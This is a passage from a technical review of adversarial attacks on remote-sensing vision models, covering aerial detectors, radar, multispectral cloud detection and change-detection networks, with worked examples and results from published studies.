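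Several results support this, though none isolates the effect of object size. Lian and colleagues used attention maps, which estimate which parts of an image most influence a network, and found that the background plays a key role in detecting aircraft. They also drew on earlier work showing that patches do more damage when they are larger or closer to the target. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) starts from the same observations and presents an attack that alters only the target's surroundings. Li, Xu and colleagues found that a digital attack on a whole overhead image was much stronger than one confined to the objects. But the whole-image attack could also alter many more pixels, so context may not explain all of the difference.

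Natural damage also seems to affect small objects more. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) added clouds to overhead images and noticed that detectors were more likely to miss small vehicles than planes. In one example, clouds weakened the RoI Transformer detector's response to the objects they covered and strengthened its response to the cloudy background, which led to more false detections.

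Crowding could help or hinder an attacker. Cars in a full car park leave no room for ground strips, and an attacker who wants to empty the whole scene has to suppress every car. But a single patch in a crowded scene is close to many targets, so it might affect several at once. In digital examples from Hartnett and colleagues, a patch made for their xView detector produced false boxes on itself and also suppressed real objects elsewhere in satellite images. On aerial images of cars from COWC, the same patch produced false boxes but did not suppress the cars around it. These examples cover only a few images, and the xView detector performed poorly even without a patch (its mAP was 0.05). They show that a patch can affect objects around it, but not whether this is more likely in a denser scene.

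### A steady view from above

Objects vary less in size across satellite images than across ground-level ones, because a satellite's distance from the ground changes far less. A pedestrian who walks from 20 metres to 2 metres from a camera becomes ten times as tall in the image. Czaja and colleagues point out that an attacker often knows the likely viewing geometry in advance, and that strongly tilted images are less useful to the analyst because their resolution is worse.

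A satellite looking down at 30 degrees from the vertical is 15% farther from a patch on flat ground than it would be directly overhead, ignoring the Earth's curvature. The patch therefore appears at 87% of its normal width. Foreshortening in the direction of the tilt shrinks its length by a further 13%, to 75% of normal. An attacker can simulate this range of sizes during optimisation. The range may be much wider for a drone, since descending from 120 metres to 40 metres triples the apparent size of everything below.

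A patch on a roof also stays in view from above. *ARMOR* argues that aerial patches suffer less from obstruction and changes in camera angle, which allows "straightforward transfer from digital to physical attacks". The claim about obstruction and angle is plausible, but the claim of straightforward transfer is too optimistic. Hartnett and colleagues' desert patches faced upwards on a car roof and still failed, probably because of their scale.

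Randomly rotating a pattern during optimisation helps it work on vehicles that point in any direction, but the same pattern then has to work at many angles. A building doesn't pose this problem if the images always have north at the top, because it then appears at the same angle in each one.

A detector designed to respond the same way at every angle might be harder to confuse. One such detector, ReDet, was the most robust to natural degradation in He and colleagues' tests, but they did not attack it. The design could even help an attacker, because a pattern that fools the detector at one angle should also fool it at others.

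### What happens before the image reaches the detector?

Satellite scenes are usually too large for a detector to process at once, so software cuts them into tiles. He and colleagues used tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with an overlap of 200 pixels, so a new tile starts every 824 pixels. Away from the edges of the scene, about 43% of the ground appears in two or more tiles. At 30 cm per pixel, the overlap is 60 metres wide, just enough for a large airliner to appear whole in at least one tile.

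Overlap between tiles should make objects harder to hide. If an aircraft appears in two tiles and the detector finds it in either one, the aircraft normally remains in the combined output. An attack that hides the aircraft therefore has to work in both tiles, where its position and surroundings differ, while an attack that adds a false object has to work in only one. Tiling also limits a patch's reach, because a patch can't affect a tile that contains no part of it.

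These effects are inferred from how tiling works. Hartnett and colleagues cut xView images into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels and say that tiling has little effect on Faster R-CNN's predictions, apart from confining each proposed region to one tile. They don't report a comparison of attacks with and without tiling.

Haze reduces the contrast of everything beneath it. If 60% of the light from the ground reaches the sensor and the haze adds a constant 80 levels, patch colours of 40 and 200 become 104 and 200, so the difference between them falls from 160 to 96. Sunlight can cause glare, as it did on the Jeep in the desert test, and a low sun casts longer shadows. Czaja and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing images with the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon, less than 20% cloud cover and a viewing angle within 30 degrees of the vertical, so their success rates apply to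 fairly easy conditions.

An attacker who edits the image file can hide the changes in artificial haze. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes FogFool, an attack on scene classifiers that optimises the shape of artificial fog while keeping the image natural-looking. It also cites an earlier attack that added artificial clouds to overhead images to disrupt detection of prominent objects. Nobody can shape real fog this precisely, so the threat comes mainly from digital editing.

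Compression and resampling should especially weaken faint perturbations. If a digital attack raises two neighbouring pixels by two levels and lowers the next two by the same amount, averaging the four pixels into one removes the change. Larger perturbations can also be fragile. Hartnett and colleagues' digital patch stopped working after slight shrinking with the gentlest of the six resampling methods they tried. An attacker who knows the processing steps could include them in the optimisation, but an owner who then changes the steps may undo some of the benefit.

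### How do attacks compare with ordinary bad images?

He and colleagues measured how natural image degradation affects detectors when there is no attacker. They trained 11 rotated-box detectors on clean DOTA images, then tested them on images with 19 types of simulated damage at five levels of severity. A separate test added real clouds taken from Landsat 8 images. The table shows the share of clean AP50 (the paper's name for mAP50) that the detectors kept, as a range across all 11.

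| Type of degradation | Share of clean AP50 kept |
|---|---|
| Noise | 27–35% |
| Blur | 50–58% |
| Weather, such as snow, frost and fog | 62–73% |
| Digital, such as JPEG compression and lower contrast | 64–69% |
| Added clouds | 79–86% |

Averaged over the 19 types of natural damage, the detectors' AP50 fell from between 68.4 and 76.7 to between 37.3 and 45.9, so natural damage can be as harmful as some attacks. Oriented R-CNN fell from 75.7 to 21.7 under Gaussian noise. The same type of detector fell from 83.3 to 4.0 under the white-box attack of Li, Xu and colleagues.

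The attack's changes were much fainter than the random noise but did more damage, because random noise mostly cancels out. The two experiments had different clean scores, so their results are not exactly comparable.

A detector that copes well with bad weather may still be vulnerable to an attack. In the benchmark of Mei and colleagues, YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 coped best with natural noise and weather and were also the most accurate on clean images. But YOLOv3 ranked in the top five against only one of the four patch attacks. The rankings for natural noise may largely reflect accuracy on clean images, and patches seem to disrupt that order.

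He and colleagues found that the backbone mattered more than whether a detector had one stage or two. RoI Transformer kept 52% of its AP50 with a ResNet50 backbone, 56% with a small Swin Transformer and 64% with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size. It kept 62% with the largest Swin Transformer.

*REOBench*, a later benchmark by Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), tested foundation models, which are networks trained on large image collections and then adapted to specific tasks. With these models as backbones, Oriented R-CNN lost 5.5 to 8.5 points of mAP on average on damaged DIOR images. In two families of models, the larger and smaller versions both lost about 9% of their clean score. The larger versions lost more points, but they also started about ten points higher.

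Changes in scale did the most harm to seven of the eight backbones. Differences in altitude and resizing can therefore reduce the detector's accuracy as well as a patch's effectiveness. The foundation models lost a much smaller share of their accuracy than He and colleagues' detectors, but the two benchmarks used different images and damaged them differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the foundation models are more robust. Neither benchmark included adversarial attacks.

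### Why printed patterns don't carry over to radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it receives at successive points along its path into an image. It works at night and through cloud. A pixel's brightness depends on how strongly the ground reflects microwaves back, so the colours of a printed patch have no direct equivalent in a SAR image.

In radar images, echoes from many small surfaces within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other, which gives even a uniform field a grainy look called speckle. Speckle can obscure an attacker's pattern, and some digital attacks suppress it to transfer better between models, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) in *SAIPAS*. The same vehicle can also look very different on the next pass, because a metal surface that reflects strongly towards the radar from one direction may be almost dark from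 another.

Proposed physical attacks usually place corner reflectors (metal plates set at right angles to each other) on or near the target. These produce strong echoes, but an attacker can't use them to create an arbitrary pattern pixel by pixel. The effect depends on each reflector's shape, position and orientation, and on how the radar system turns the echoes into an image.

Lemeire and colleagues simulated this process and optimised the reflectors without assuming that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. With four reflectors and full access to the model, they fooled a target classifier 69.1% of the time. They say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. However, people find SAR images hard to interpret and may not notice that something looks wrong, which helps the attacker.

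Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a ship detector digitally. Ships usually appear brighter than the sea around them. Instead of pasting a pattern over a ship, the attack subtracts one from it:

x′ = x − δ ⊙ M,

where x is the image, δ is the patch and M marks the area it covers. If a ship's pixel has a value of 180 and the patch has a value of 60 there, the new value is 120. The method also ties the patch's average strength to the brightness of the area, so the result looks less artificial.

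On 100 test images, the attack reduced the mAP50 of a YOLOv5 model from 97.9 to 37.2. (The paper's text gives the clean score as 96.7.) The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false detections rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. An older patch attack reduced mAP50 only to 64.0, but this comparison favours the new method, which used the true labels to place its patches, while the older patches were placed at random. No test dimmed the ships by the same amount without an optimised pattern, so some of the damage may come from making them darker.

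Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jamming transmitter could produce the patch physically, but they did not test this. To darken a ship in the image, the transmitter's signal would have to cancel part of the ship's echo, which requires precise timing and control of the wave.

### Do extra spectral bands protect a model?

Multispectral sensors record several bands of light, including some that people can't see. The most relevant experiment was an attack on a cloud detector, which classifies a whole scene as cloudy or clear rather than drawing boxes around objects. Some satellites use such a model to discard cloudy images before transmission, so an attacker could try to make a clear scene look cloudy to get its image discarded.

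Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and converted the results to the 13 bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites. They optimised a pattern of paint mixtures against a detector that used only three bands, and added it digitally to clear scenes. The detector's accuracy on these scenes fell from 100% to 19%. With a detector that used all 13 bands and a new pattern optimised against it, accuracy fell only to 96%. The accuracy of larger three-band networks still fell to between 25% and 38%, so the extra bands seem to have protected the detector more than extra network capacity did.

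A likely reason is that one coat of paint sets the reflectance in every band at once, so a mixture that looks like cloud in blue light may look wrong in the infrared. Camouflage adds another constraint. When the pattern also had to resemble desert in visible light, the three-band detector's accuracy fell only to 37%.

The pattern was 100 pixels wide at 20 metres per pixel, so a physical version would cover 2 by 2 kilometres. Splitting it into six patterns of half the width didn't solve the problem, because they covered 50% more ground in total and still left accuracy at 63% to 72%.

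This result comes from one small network and one type of attack, so it doesn't show that a multispectral aircraft or ship detector would be equally well protected. An attacker who edits the image file can also change each band independently. Having 13 bands instead of three gives that attacker more values to alter, which could make the model easier to fool.

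## What changes when a model compares two dates?

A change detector compares two images, and an attacker can alter either or both. To hide a new hangar, the attacker can make the later image more like the earlier one, or the earlier image more like the later one. Researchers have published very few attacks on binary change detection. Much of the concern about them comes from how the models work and from tests with naturally degraded images.

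### Where do the two images meet?

Concatenation stacks the two images, or their features, as extra channels. Later layers learn how to compare the dates, and the comparison need not be a subtraction. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the gradient with respect to either image.

Differencing subtracts the features of one date from those of the other, often keeping only the size of the difference. If f is the encoder and δ is a perturbation added to the later image, the attacker can work directly on the distance

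‖f(x₂ + δ) − f(x₁)‖.

Reducing this distance at a new hangar tends to hide the change, and increasing it over untouched grass tends to create a false one. The attacker needs the encoder for this, but not the decoder.

Differencing can cause errors even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues point out that it is often too sensitive to misalignment and marks false changes along the edges of objects. Suppose an unchanged hangar on grass is 40 pixels long and 20 wide, and the later image is shifted 2 pixels along the hangar's length. At each end, a strip of 2 by 20 pixels shows hangar on one date and grass on the other. A detector that compares the images pixel by pixel would wrongly mark those 80 pixels as changed.

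Attention between dates lets each location in one image draw on several locations in the other. The network scores how well the locations match and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a location in the later image scores 2 against the correct place in the earlier image and 0 against two other places. The usual softmax function gives the correct place a weight of 0.79. If a perturbation changes the correct place's score to 0.5 and the other two to 1.5 and 0, the correct place's weight falls to 0.23, and the model compares the location mostly with the wrong ground.

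Attention can also carry a disturbance to distant parts of the image. In *Bi-temporal Attention Transformer for Building Change Detection and Building Damage Assessment*, Lu, Wei and Nguyen restrict attention to windows so that the model ignores remote and irrelevant areas. The windows should also limit how far a patch's influence spreads through that layer, though they were not designed for that.

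Some newer detectors combine several comparisons. *FAF-CD* (Wang, Makrogiannis and Kambhamettu, 2026) aligns the features of the two dates, then compares them using attention, their frequencies across the whole image, and wavelets, which pick out local edges. A small network sets the weight of each comparison. An attack that disturbs only one comparison may leave the others intact, but it might also shift the weights towards the corrupted one.

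### A detector simple enough to work out by hand

Take a detector that uses one brightness value per pixel and marks the pixel as changed if

w(x₂ − x₁) > τ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the earlier and later values, w is a weight and τ is a threshold. Suppose w is 0.5, τ is 8.5, and a new hangar raises a pixel from 90 to 110. The attacker wants to hide the hangar and can change each value by at most two levels.

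| What the attacker alters | Earlier value | Later value | Score | Marked as changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 110 | 10 | Yes |
| Later image only | 90 | 108 | 9 | Yes |
| Both, in opposite directions | 92 | 108 | 8 | No |
| Both, in the same direction | 92 | 112 | 10 | Yes |

Suppose a detector scores change at a pixel by multiplying the difference between the two images by a weight w, and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. Altering one image shifts the score by at most |w|ε. Altering both in opposite directions shifts it by up to 2|w|ε, while identical changes cancel. If the detector sums over many pixels, the shifts add up too, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and altering both images still doubles the largest possible shift.

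An equal shift in both dates' values cancels out only if the model gives the dates equal and opposite weights. A linear detector that stacks the images can learn a weight of 0.5 for the later value and −0.4 for the earlier one. Raising both values by two levels then shifts its score by 0.2.

Deep networks can break these rules even when both images pass through the same encoder. Many units in a network output zero until their input passes a certain level. For example, a unit might output the amount by which brightness exceeds 100. For the hangar pixel, it gives 0 for the earlier image and 10 for the later one. If the attacker raises both values by two levels, the outputs are 0 and 12, so identical perturbations change the difference from 10 to 12. Opposite perturbations give 0 and 8, the same outputs as altering the later image alone, because the earlier value stays below 100 either way.

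The cancellation rule is partly true. If the two images were identical, adding the same perturbation to both would keep them identical, and a Siamese model that relies only on feature differences would still find no change. Real pairs are never identical, because the light, season and viewing angle differ. In the semantic models that Yu and colleagues attacked, altering the images from both dates did more damage than altering one, but less than twice as much.

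### Hiding a change and inventing one

A fall in F-score doesn't show whether an attack hid real changes or added false ones. Yu and colleagues measure the two separately:

suppression rate = real changes found before the attack but missed after it / real changes found before the attack

hallucination rate = unchanged pixels marked as changed after the attack / all unchanged pixels

Suppose a scene has 100,000 pixels, 5,000 of which changed, and the model correctly marks 4,000 of the changed pixels before the attack. If the attack makes the model miss 1,000 of those 4,000, the suppression rate is 25%. If the attacked model also marks 4,750 of the 95,000 unchanged pixels, the hallucination rate is only 5%, but the false pixels outnumber the 3,000 remaining correct ones. The hallucination rate includes any false alarms the model already made before the attack, so it should be reported with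 the same rate measured without the attack.

Inventing a change should be easier in some respects than hiding one. To hide a new hangar, the attacker has to bring its features close to those of the grass that was there before. To invent a change, the attacker can move the two images' features apart in many directions, although the decoder may ignore differences that don't look like a new building.

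The physical attacks would also differ. An attacker might hide a new building by covering its roof with a pattern, or create a false one by placing a pattern on open ground. To conceal a demolition, the attacker would need to make the site still look like a roof.

### Who can alter which date?

A physical attacker can usually change only the later image, because the earlier one is already in an archive when the attack begins. But in regular monitoring, the later image of one comparison often becomes the earlier image of the next. Suppose an agency compares January with June, then June with December. Someone could lay a roof-like sheet on the ground before June, accept one false alarm, and put up a real building under it before December. Both images in the second comparison would then show a roof. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an analyst who investigated the June alarm might discover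 the sheet.

An attacker with access to stored files could alter either image, or both. With access to both, the attacker can apply opposite perturbations, as in the linear example, and optimise them together on the exact pair that the model will compare.

A physical attacker has less information. They may be able to buy the archived image, but they have to design the pattern before the later one is taken, without knowing its light, haze or viewing angle. The pattern therefore has to work across a range of conditions. An attacker who tampers with the archive before the next image arrives faces the same uncertainty.

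### Attacks on building change detectors

*Towards Generalizable Physical Attacks Against Remote Sensing Building Change Detection* by Hao, Dang and Li (2025) is the most directly relevant study. According to Yu and colleagues, the attack uses patches in the later image against models that mark buildings as changed or unchanged. The study showed that altering only one of the two images can disrupt the change map.

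Their description leaves out the models and datasets. It also doesn't explain how Hao and colleagues made the attack generalise, which could mean that one patch works on new buildings, on other detectors or under different light. It doesn't mention whether anyone printed a patch and photographed it from above. The word "physical" doesn't settle this, since at least one earlier patch for overhead detectors was tested in computer-rendered scenes. The study supports the idea that a physical attacker could succeed without touching the archive, but the description gives no success rates.

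Yu and colleagues report more detailed figures from a digital test. Their six models also name land cover, but each has a separate output that marks pixels as changed or unchanged. In one experiment they attacked only that output, using PGD with full access to the model to raise the loss on the change map. The attack ran for ten steps and altered both images by at most 2/255.

The table gives averages over four datasets. Attack success here is the relative fall in the F-score for binary change, so an attack success of 80% reduces an F-score of 80% to 16%.

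| Model | How it combines the dates | Clean F-score (%) | Relative fall under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | Concatenation | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| BGSNet | Attention between dates, differencing | 76.6 | 72.3 |
| CPGNet | Differencing, concatenation | 80.1 | 75.5 |
| ChangeMamba | State-space model, concatenation | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| FoBa | Multiplication, concatenation | 78.4 | 85.2 |
| EGMSNet | Differencing | 80.1 | 85.6 |

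(A state-space model reads an image as a sequence and carries information forward from one position to the next.)

None of these ways of combining the dates prevented a large fall in score. The results don't clearly show that differencing is more fragile than stacking. The model that only subtracts features lost the most and the one that only stacks them lost the least, but FoBa, which doesn't use differencing, lost almost as much as EGMSNet. The models also have different encoders and sizes, and HRSCD4 started with the lowest score. A detector built only for binary change might respond differently, because these models also learned to recognise land cover.

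A fair comparison would change only how the network combines the dates. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) makes a similar comparison for misalignment, training and testing early concatenation, Siamese processing and attention between dates under a single protocol. Running PGD on a similar set of models would show whether the way a model combines dates affects its robustness to attack.

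### Disaster damage and radar

Nobody seems to have published a deliberate attack on a disaster-damage model or a radar change detector. Damage models compare images from before and after a disaster and grade each building from undamaged to destroyed. Many are trained on xBD, a dataset of satellite image pairs from 19 disasters.

*xFBD* (2022) tested the five best entries in xView2, the competition based on the xBD dataset. In each altered pair, the later image shows the undamaged scene from before the disaster, with one damaged building spliced into it. All five models were surprisingly poor at detecting these buildings. They had apparently learned to assess a building's damage partly from its neighbours, since damaged buildings in xBD tend to stand close together.

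Nobody optimised this edit against a model, and the damage was still visible, so it was not an adversarial attack. But it suggests that an attacker with access to the later image file could hide damage to a building by replacing the rubble around it with intact surroundings, leaving the building itself unedited.

Floods complicate this because the correct label depends partly on a building's surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that under xBD's damage scale, water around a building counts as minor damage even if the building looks intact. If someone paints floodwater into the later image and the model reports minor damage, that label is correct for the altered image, so a more robust model would assign it too.

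The available tests on radar images use random noise. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Change Detection via Siamese Adaptive Fusion Network* (2021) multiplied radar images by simulated speckle and found that accuracy dropped quickly as the noise grew stronger. The results don't show how well the detector would withstand noise designed to fool it.

A physical attacker would probably find it easier to fake a change in radar images than to hide a real one. A corner reflector placed on the ground between two satellite passes makes that spot brighter in the later image, and a change detector may flag it. To hide a new metal building, the attacker would have to weaken or redirect its echo.

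### Does training against false changes help?

Autumn leaves, longer shadows or a different camera angle can make two images differ even when nothing relevant has changed on the ground. Researchers call these differences pseudo-changes and often try to make change detection models ignore them.

Even without an attacker, change detectors can perform poorly on images that differ from their training data. In *Causal Decoupling Domain Generalization for Remote Sensing Change Detection*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained ten existing detectors and one of their own on one dataset and tested them on another. In two tests where both datasets showed building changes in optical images, the existing detectors had F-scores of 65% to 77%, and the new one scored 79% and 83%. In two tests with optical training images and radar test images, the existing detectors scored only 5% to 39%, and the new one scored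 65% and 46%. The new detector separates features of the changed object from features of the scene, because other detectors may mistake scene features for change in unfamiliar places.

Other methods change the training data or the training task. *Unsupervised building change detection in remote sensing images* creates artificial image pairs with both building changes and irrelevant variations in light and colour, so that the detector can learn to tell them apart. In *Advancing Weakly-Supervised Change Detection in Satellite Images via Adversarial Class Prompting*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) work with detectors that are told during training only whether an image pair contains a change, not where it is. These detectors often mistake background variation for object changes. The method aims to correct such mistakes, not to stop an attacker, despite the word "adversarial" in its name.

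*DiffRegCD* (2025) addresses misalignment by aligning the images and detecting changes in one model. On a set of street-level image pairs, the model kept more than 80% of its normal performance under artificial shifts, rotations and other distortions, while similar models got much worse under large displacements. When Dong and colleagues moved the later image by 8 pixels, their detector's IoU on LEVIR-CD fell only from 86.25% to 83.23%. However, they had trained it on pairs with the same shift, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform under an unexpected one.

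A linear detector shows why such training may not stop a deliberate attack. Suppose its score is the sum of the differences between the two images at four pixels, weighted by 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the weather makes the later image 20 levels brighter everywhere, the contributions cancel and the score stays the same. But an attacker who changes the four pixels by +2, −2, +2 and −2 levels shifts the score by 4. Uniform brightening has no effect as long as the weights add up to zero, while the attacker's effect depends on the sum of their absolute values, which can still be large.

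Training against pseudo-changes could still help somewhat. It might make a detector rely less on faint textures that an attacker can easily alter, and a detector that tolerates haze should be harder to fool with artificial haze. The training could also create a new weakness, because a detector that has learned to dismiss dark patches as shadows might more easily miss a new roof with a dark pattern on it.

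Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that models can tolerate accidental disturbances and still be vulnerable to attack. Random noise lowered the F-score for semantic change by at most 0.05%, and moving each image by up to one pixel in either direction lowered it by 1.4% to 3.2%. PGD lowered it by more than 85% in the same models. The comparison with noise somewhat exaggerates the gap because the noise was weaker than the attack, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the allowed change. The models also had no special training against pseudo-changes beyond what their designs already include.

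Tests with stronger natural disturbances don't answer the question either. *ChangeJEPA* (2026) changed the light, shadow, cloud and noise in the earlier image only. Its detector outperformed the comparison model, especially at high severity, but still lost considerable accuracy. *Non-Registration Change Detection* (2025) includes a distortion that imitates glare from reflective objects or counter-surveillance equipment. Such glare could be deliberate, but the distortion was not optimised against any detector.

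Researchers could train the same change detector with and without artificial changes in season, light and alignment, then attack both versions directly to measure the benefit of that training. They would need to report hidden and invented changes separately, because training that reduces false alarms could make real changes easier to hide.

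## How do semantic change-detection models fail under attack?

Under attack, semantic change-detection models often still mark change in roughly the right places but label the land cover wrongly. When Yu and colleagues attacked six models, the average F-score for semantic change fell from 61.5–76.0% to 8.0–11.3%, while the score for binary change lost only 23% to 32% of its value. The change mask is still vulnerable when it is the target. This attack targeted the final maps, whereas the one described earlier targeted the mask and removed 70% to 86% of the binary score.

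### How three outputs become two maps

Each of the six models produces a land-cover map for each date and a mask of changed pixels. The mask then blanks out the unchanged pixels in both maps. Where a new hangar replaced grass, the model therefore has to label each pixel as grass at T1 and building at T2, and also mark it as changed. If the mask misses the pixel, both labels disappear from the output.

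A semantic change-detection model's three outputs, a land-cover map for each date and a change mask, don't have to agree. Yu and Ghamisi (2026), in *MaskSCD*, retrained fourteen models and found that all of them gave contradictory outputs for some pixels, such as marking a pixel as changed but giving it the same land cover at both dates. On Hi-UCD, a set of aerial images of Tallinn, contradictory pixels made up 3% to 30% of the predicted change, even without an attack. Their own model avoids this by predicting a pair of classes for each region and counting the region as changed if the two differ. Nobody seems to have attacked this model yet. Consistency alone wouldn't make it robust, because an attack could change its prediction from "grass to building" to "water to road" without making the outputs contradictory.

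The semantic-change F-score, from *Bi-Temporal Semantic Reasoning for the Semantic Change Detection* (2021), counts a label as correct only if the pixel changed and its land-cover class is right. If a new hangar covers 400 pixels and a model marks 400 pixels as changed, 360 of them correctly, its binary F-score is 90%. The model also labels the land cover of each marked pixel on both dates, which makes 800 labels. If 640 are correct, its semantic-change F-score is 80%. An attack that leaves the change mask intact but cuts the number of correct labels to 80 lowers the semantic-change F-score to 10%, while the binary F-score stays at 90%.

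Yu and colleagues measure attack success by the relative fall in the F-score, which is 87.5% in this example. This measure is misleading where a model was already failing. One of the six models, HRSCD4, scored zero on water, trees and sports fields in one dataset before any attack, so the measured success of attacks on it is also zero for those classes.

### The main attack

The four datasets differ in resolution and number of classes. Hi-UCD has a resolution of 10 cm per pixel and nine land-cover classes. SECOND covers three Chinese cities at 0.5 to 3 metres per pixel, with six classes. JL1 shows cropland at 0.75 metres, with five classes. LandsatSCD shows a dry farming region in Xinjiang at 30 metres, with four classes.

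As in the test on the change mask, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, a perturbation budget of 2/255 for each image and ten steps of PGD. This time the loss was the sum of the errors on the two final maps. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Semantic-change F-score, clean (%) | Semantic-change F-score, attacked (%) | Relative fall (%) | Relative fall in binary F-score (%) |
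|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 61.5 | 10.8 | 85.4 | 25.5 |
| EGMSNet | 74.3 | 8.4 | 89.6 | 23.1 |
| BGSNet | 70.6 | 8.0 | 89.2 | 31.8 |
| CPGNet | 75.2 | 8.2 | 89.6 | 27.6 |
| ChangeMamba | 76.0 | 8.3 | 89.7 | 27.7 |
| FoBa | 73.5 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 23.5 |

(The relative falls are averages of the four datasets' own percentages, so they differ slightly from what the averaged scores would give.)

The differences between models are too small and uneven to support a ranking. HRSCD4 lost 89% to 99% on three of the four datasets, and it looks slightly more robust than most only because it lost 55.5% on LandsatSCD. Higher accuracy on clean images didn't make models more robust, since ChangeMamba had both the best clean score and the largest relative fall.

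The study also can't show which type of network is safer, because its two convolutional models, two transformers and two state-space models differ in many other ways.

The training, validation and test sets for SECOND add up to 6,356 image pairs, but the whole dataset has only 4,662, so the validation set is apparently also the test set. This may have raised the clean scores a little, but it can't explain drops this large.

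### Why did the change mask survive?

Yu and colleagues repeated the attack with different losses. The ranges below cover the six models, again averaged over the datasets.

| Outputs in the attack's loss | Fall in binary F-score (%) | Fall in semantic-change F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both land-cover maps | 18–50 | 59–75 |
| Change mask | 70–86 | 73–89 |
| Land-cover maps and mask | 46–72 | 67–81 |
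| Final maps | 23–32 | 85–90 |
| All of these | 44–55 | 78–85 |

The mask was at least as easy to damage as most other outputs when attacked directly. Attacking it also ruined most of the final result, because the final maps depend on the mask. It may be the better choice for an attacker who wants to do general damage. On EGMSNet, attacking the mask reduced the semantic-change score by 88.6% and the binary score by 85.6%, while attacking the final maps reduced them by 89.6% and 23.1%. On FoBa, attacking the mask reduced both scores more than attacking the final maps did.

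Adding more outputs to the loss usually weakened the attack on the final maps, probably because the same small budget must then be split among several objectives, whose gradients can point in different directions.

The way the attack combines the outputs may also have protected the mask. A hard mask has no useful gradient, so the attack multiplies each land-cover score by the mask's score for "changed" and computes the loss from the products. Suppose that at one pixel of the new hangar only two classes matter, and the model scores the earlier image 3 for grass, the correct class, and 1 for building. If the mask score is 2, the products are 6 and 2, and the loss is 0.02.

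If the attack swaps the two class scores, the products become 2 and 6 and the loss rises to 4.02. Raising the mask score to 3 would now increase the loss to 6.00, while lowering it to 1 would reduce it to 2.13. So once the label is wrong, the gradient pushes the mask towards "changed". A mask score of −2 would bring the loss back to 0.02, because the two errors cancel in the product.

By the formula for this loss, mislabelling a change conflicts with hiding it. Yu and colleagues did not test another way of combining the scores, so it is unclear how much of the mask's stability this conflict explains. A loss that rewarded both errors might damage both the labels and the mask.

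### Hidden, invented and mislabelled changes

Besides the suppression rate (for hidden changes) and the hallucination rate (for false ones), Yu and colleagues use a third rate for semantic models, transition corruption:

real changes still marked as changed but with a wrong before-and-after pair / real changes still marked as changed.

Suppose the attack hides 36 of the hangar's 360 detected pixels, and 320 of the remaining 324 have a wrong label on at least one date. The attack has then hidden 10% of the detected pixels, and transition corruption is 98.8%. These rates have different denominators, so they can't be added together or read as shares of the total error.

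The study doesn't give the rate of wrong transitions before the attack, but its F-scores allow a similar comparison. The binary and semantic-change scores both divide by the same numbers of predicted and real changes, so dividing the semantic-change score by the binary one gives the share of land-cover labels that are right on correctly detected changes. The last two columns show this share. All ranges cover the six models under the main attack.

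| Dataset | Suppression (%) | Hallucination (%) | Transition corruption (%) | Labels right, clean (%) | Labels right, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-UCD | 2–19 | 5–18 | 99–100 | 77–88 | 2–11 |
| JL1 | 2–44 | 18–67 | 97–100 | 88–99 | 1–33 |
| LandsatSCD | 16–35 | 4–24 | 70–91 | 97–99 | 18–54 |
| SECOND | 3–32 | 24–47 | 95–99 | 79–89 | 7–21 |

The most consistent failure is mislabeling the transition from one class to another. On Hi-UCD, the attacked models still found most of the changes they had found before, but gave almost none of them the right pair of before and after labels. An analyst who looked only at the outlines of the changed areas might notice little wrong.

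LandsatSCD is the exception, with more correct labels after the attack and fairly high suppression. It has the fewest classes, so only 12 transitions are possible, compared with 72 in Hi-UCD. The small number of transitions can't be the whole reason, since JL1 has only 20, and its transition corruption was close to 100%.

Whether an attack mainly hides real changes or creates false ones depends on the model as well as the data. Under attack on JL1, HRSCD4 marked 67% of the unchanged pixels as changed and lost only 6% of the real changes it had detected before the attack. FoBa lost 44% of its real changes and marked 20% of the unchanged pixels as changed. The HRSCD4 result would probably make an analyst suspicious, because false changes cover most of the map. The FoBa result is more useful to somebody who wants to conceal something.

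All the attacks in the study were untargeted, meaning they raised the loss without aiming for a particular one of these outcomes. Hiding one building, or making cleared forest look like old farmland, would require a targeted attack, which the study doesn't test. That could be harder, because only one result counts as success, or easier, because only a few pixels have to change.

### When the attacker can alter only one date

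Altering one image was enough to seriously lower the semantic-change score. The table shows the relative drop for each date's map and for both maps together.

| Image altered | Fall in T1 map's score (%) | Fall in T2 map's score (%) | Overall fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (T1) only | 84–91 | 30–59 | 60–73 |
| Later (T2) only | 25–58 | 82–89 | 53–70 |
| Both | 86–91 | 84–90 | 85–90 |

The map for the untouched date also lost a quarter to more than half of its score. This can happen in two ways. Both maps pass through the same change mask, so an error in the mask removes or adds pixels in both. The models also exchange information between the dates before they assign land cover, so a disturbance in one date can reach the other. Yu and colleagues report only the final maps for this experiment, so their results can't separate the two effects. Scoring the untouched date's land-cover map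 before applying the mask would separate them.

The spread was smallest in EGMSNet, which subtracts one date's features from the other's, and largest in FoBa, which multiplies and stacks them. The comparison covers one model of each kind, so it is only weak evidence that the fusion design affects the spread.

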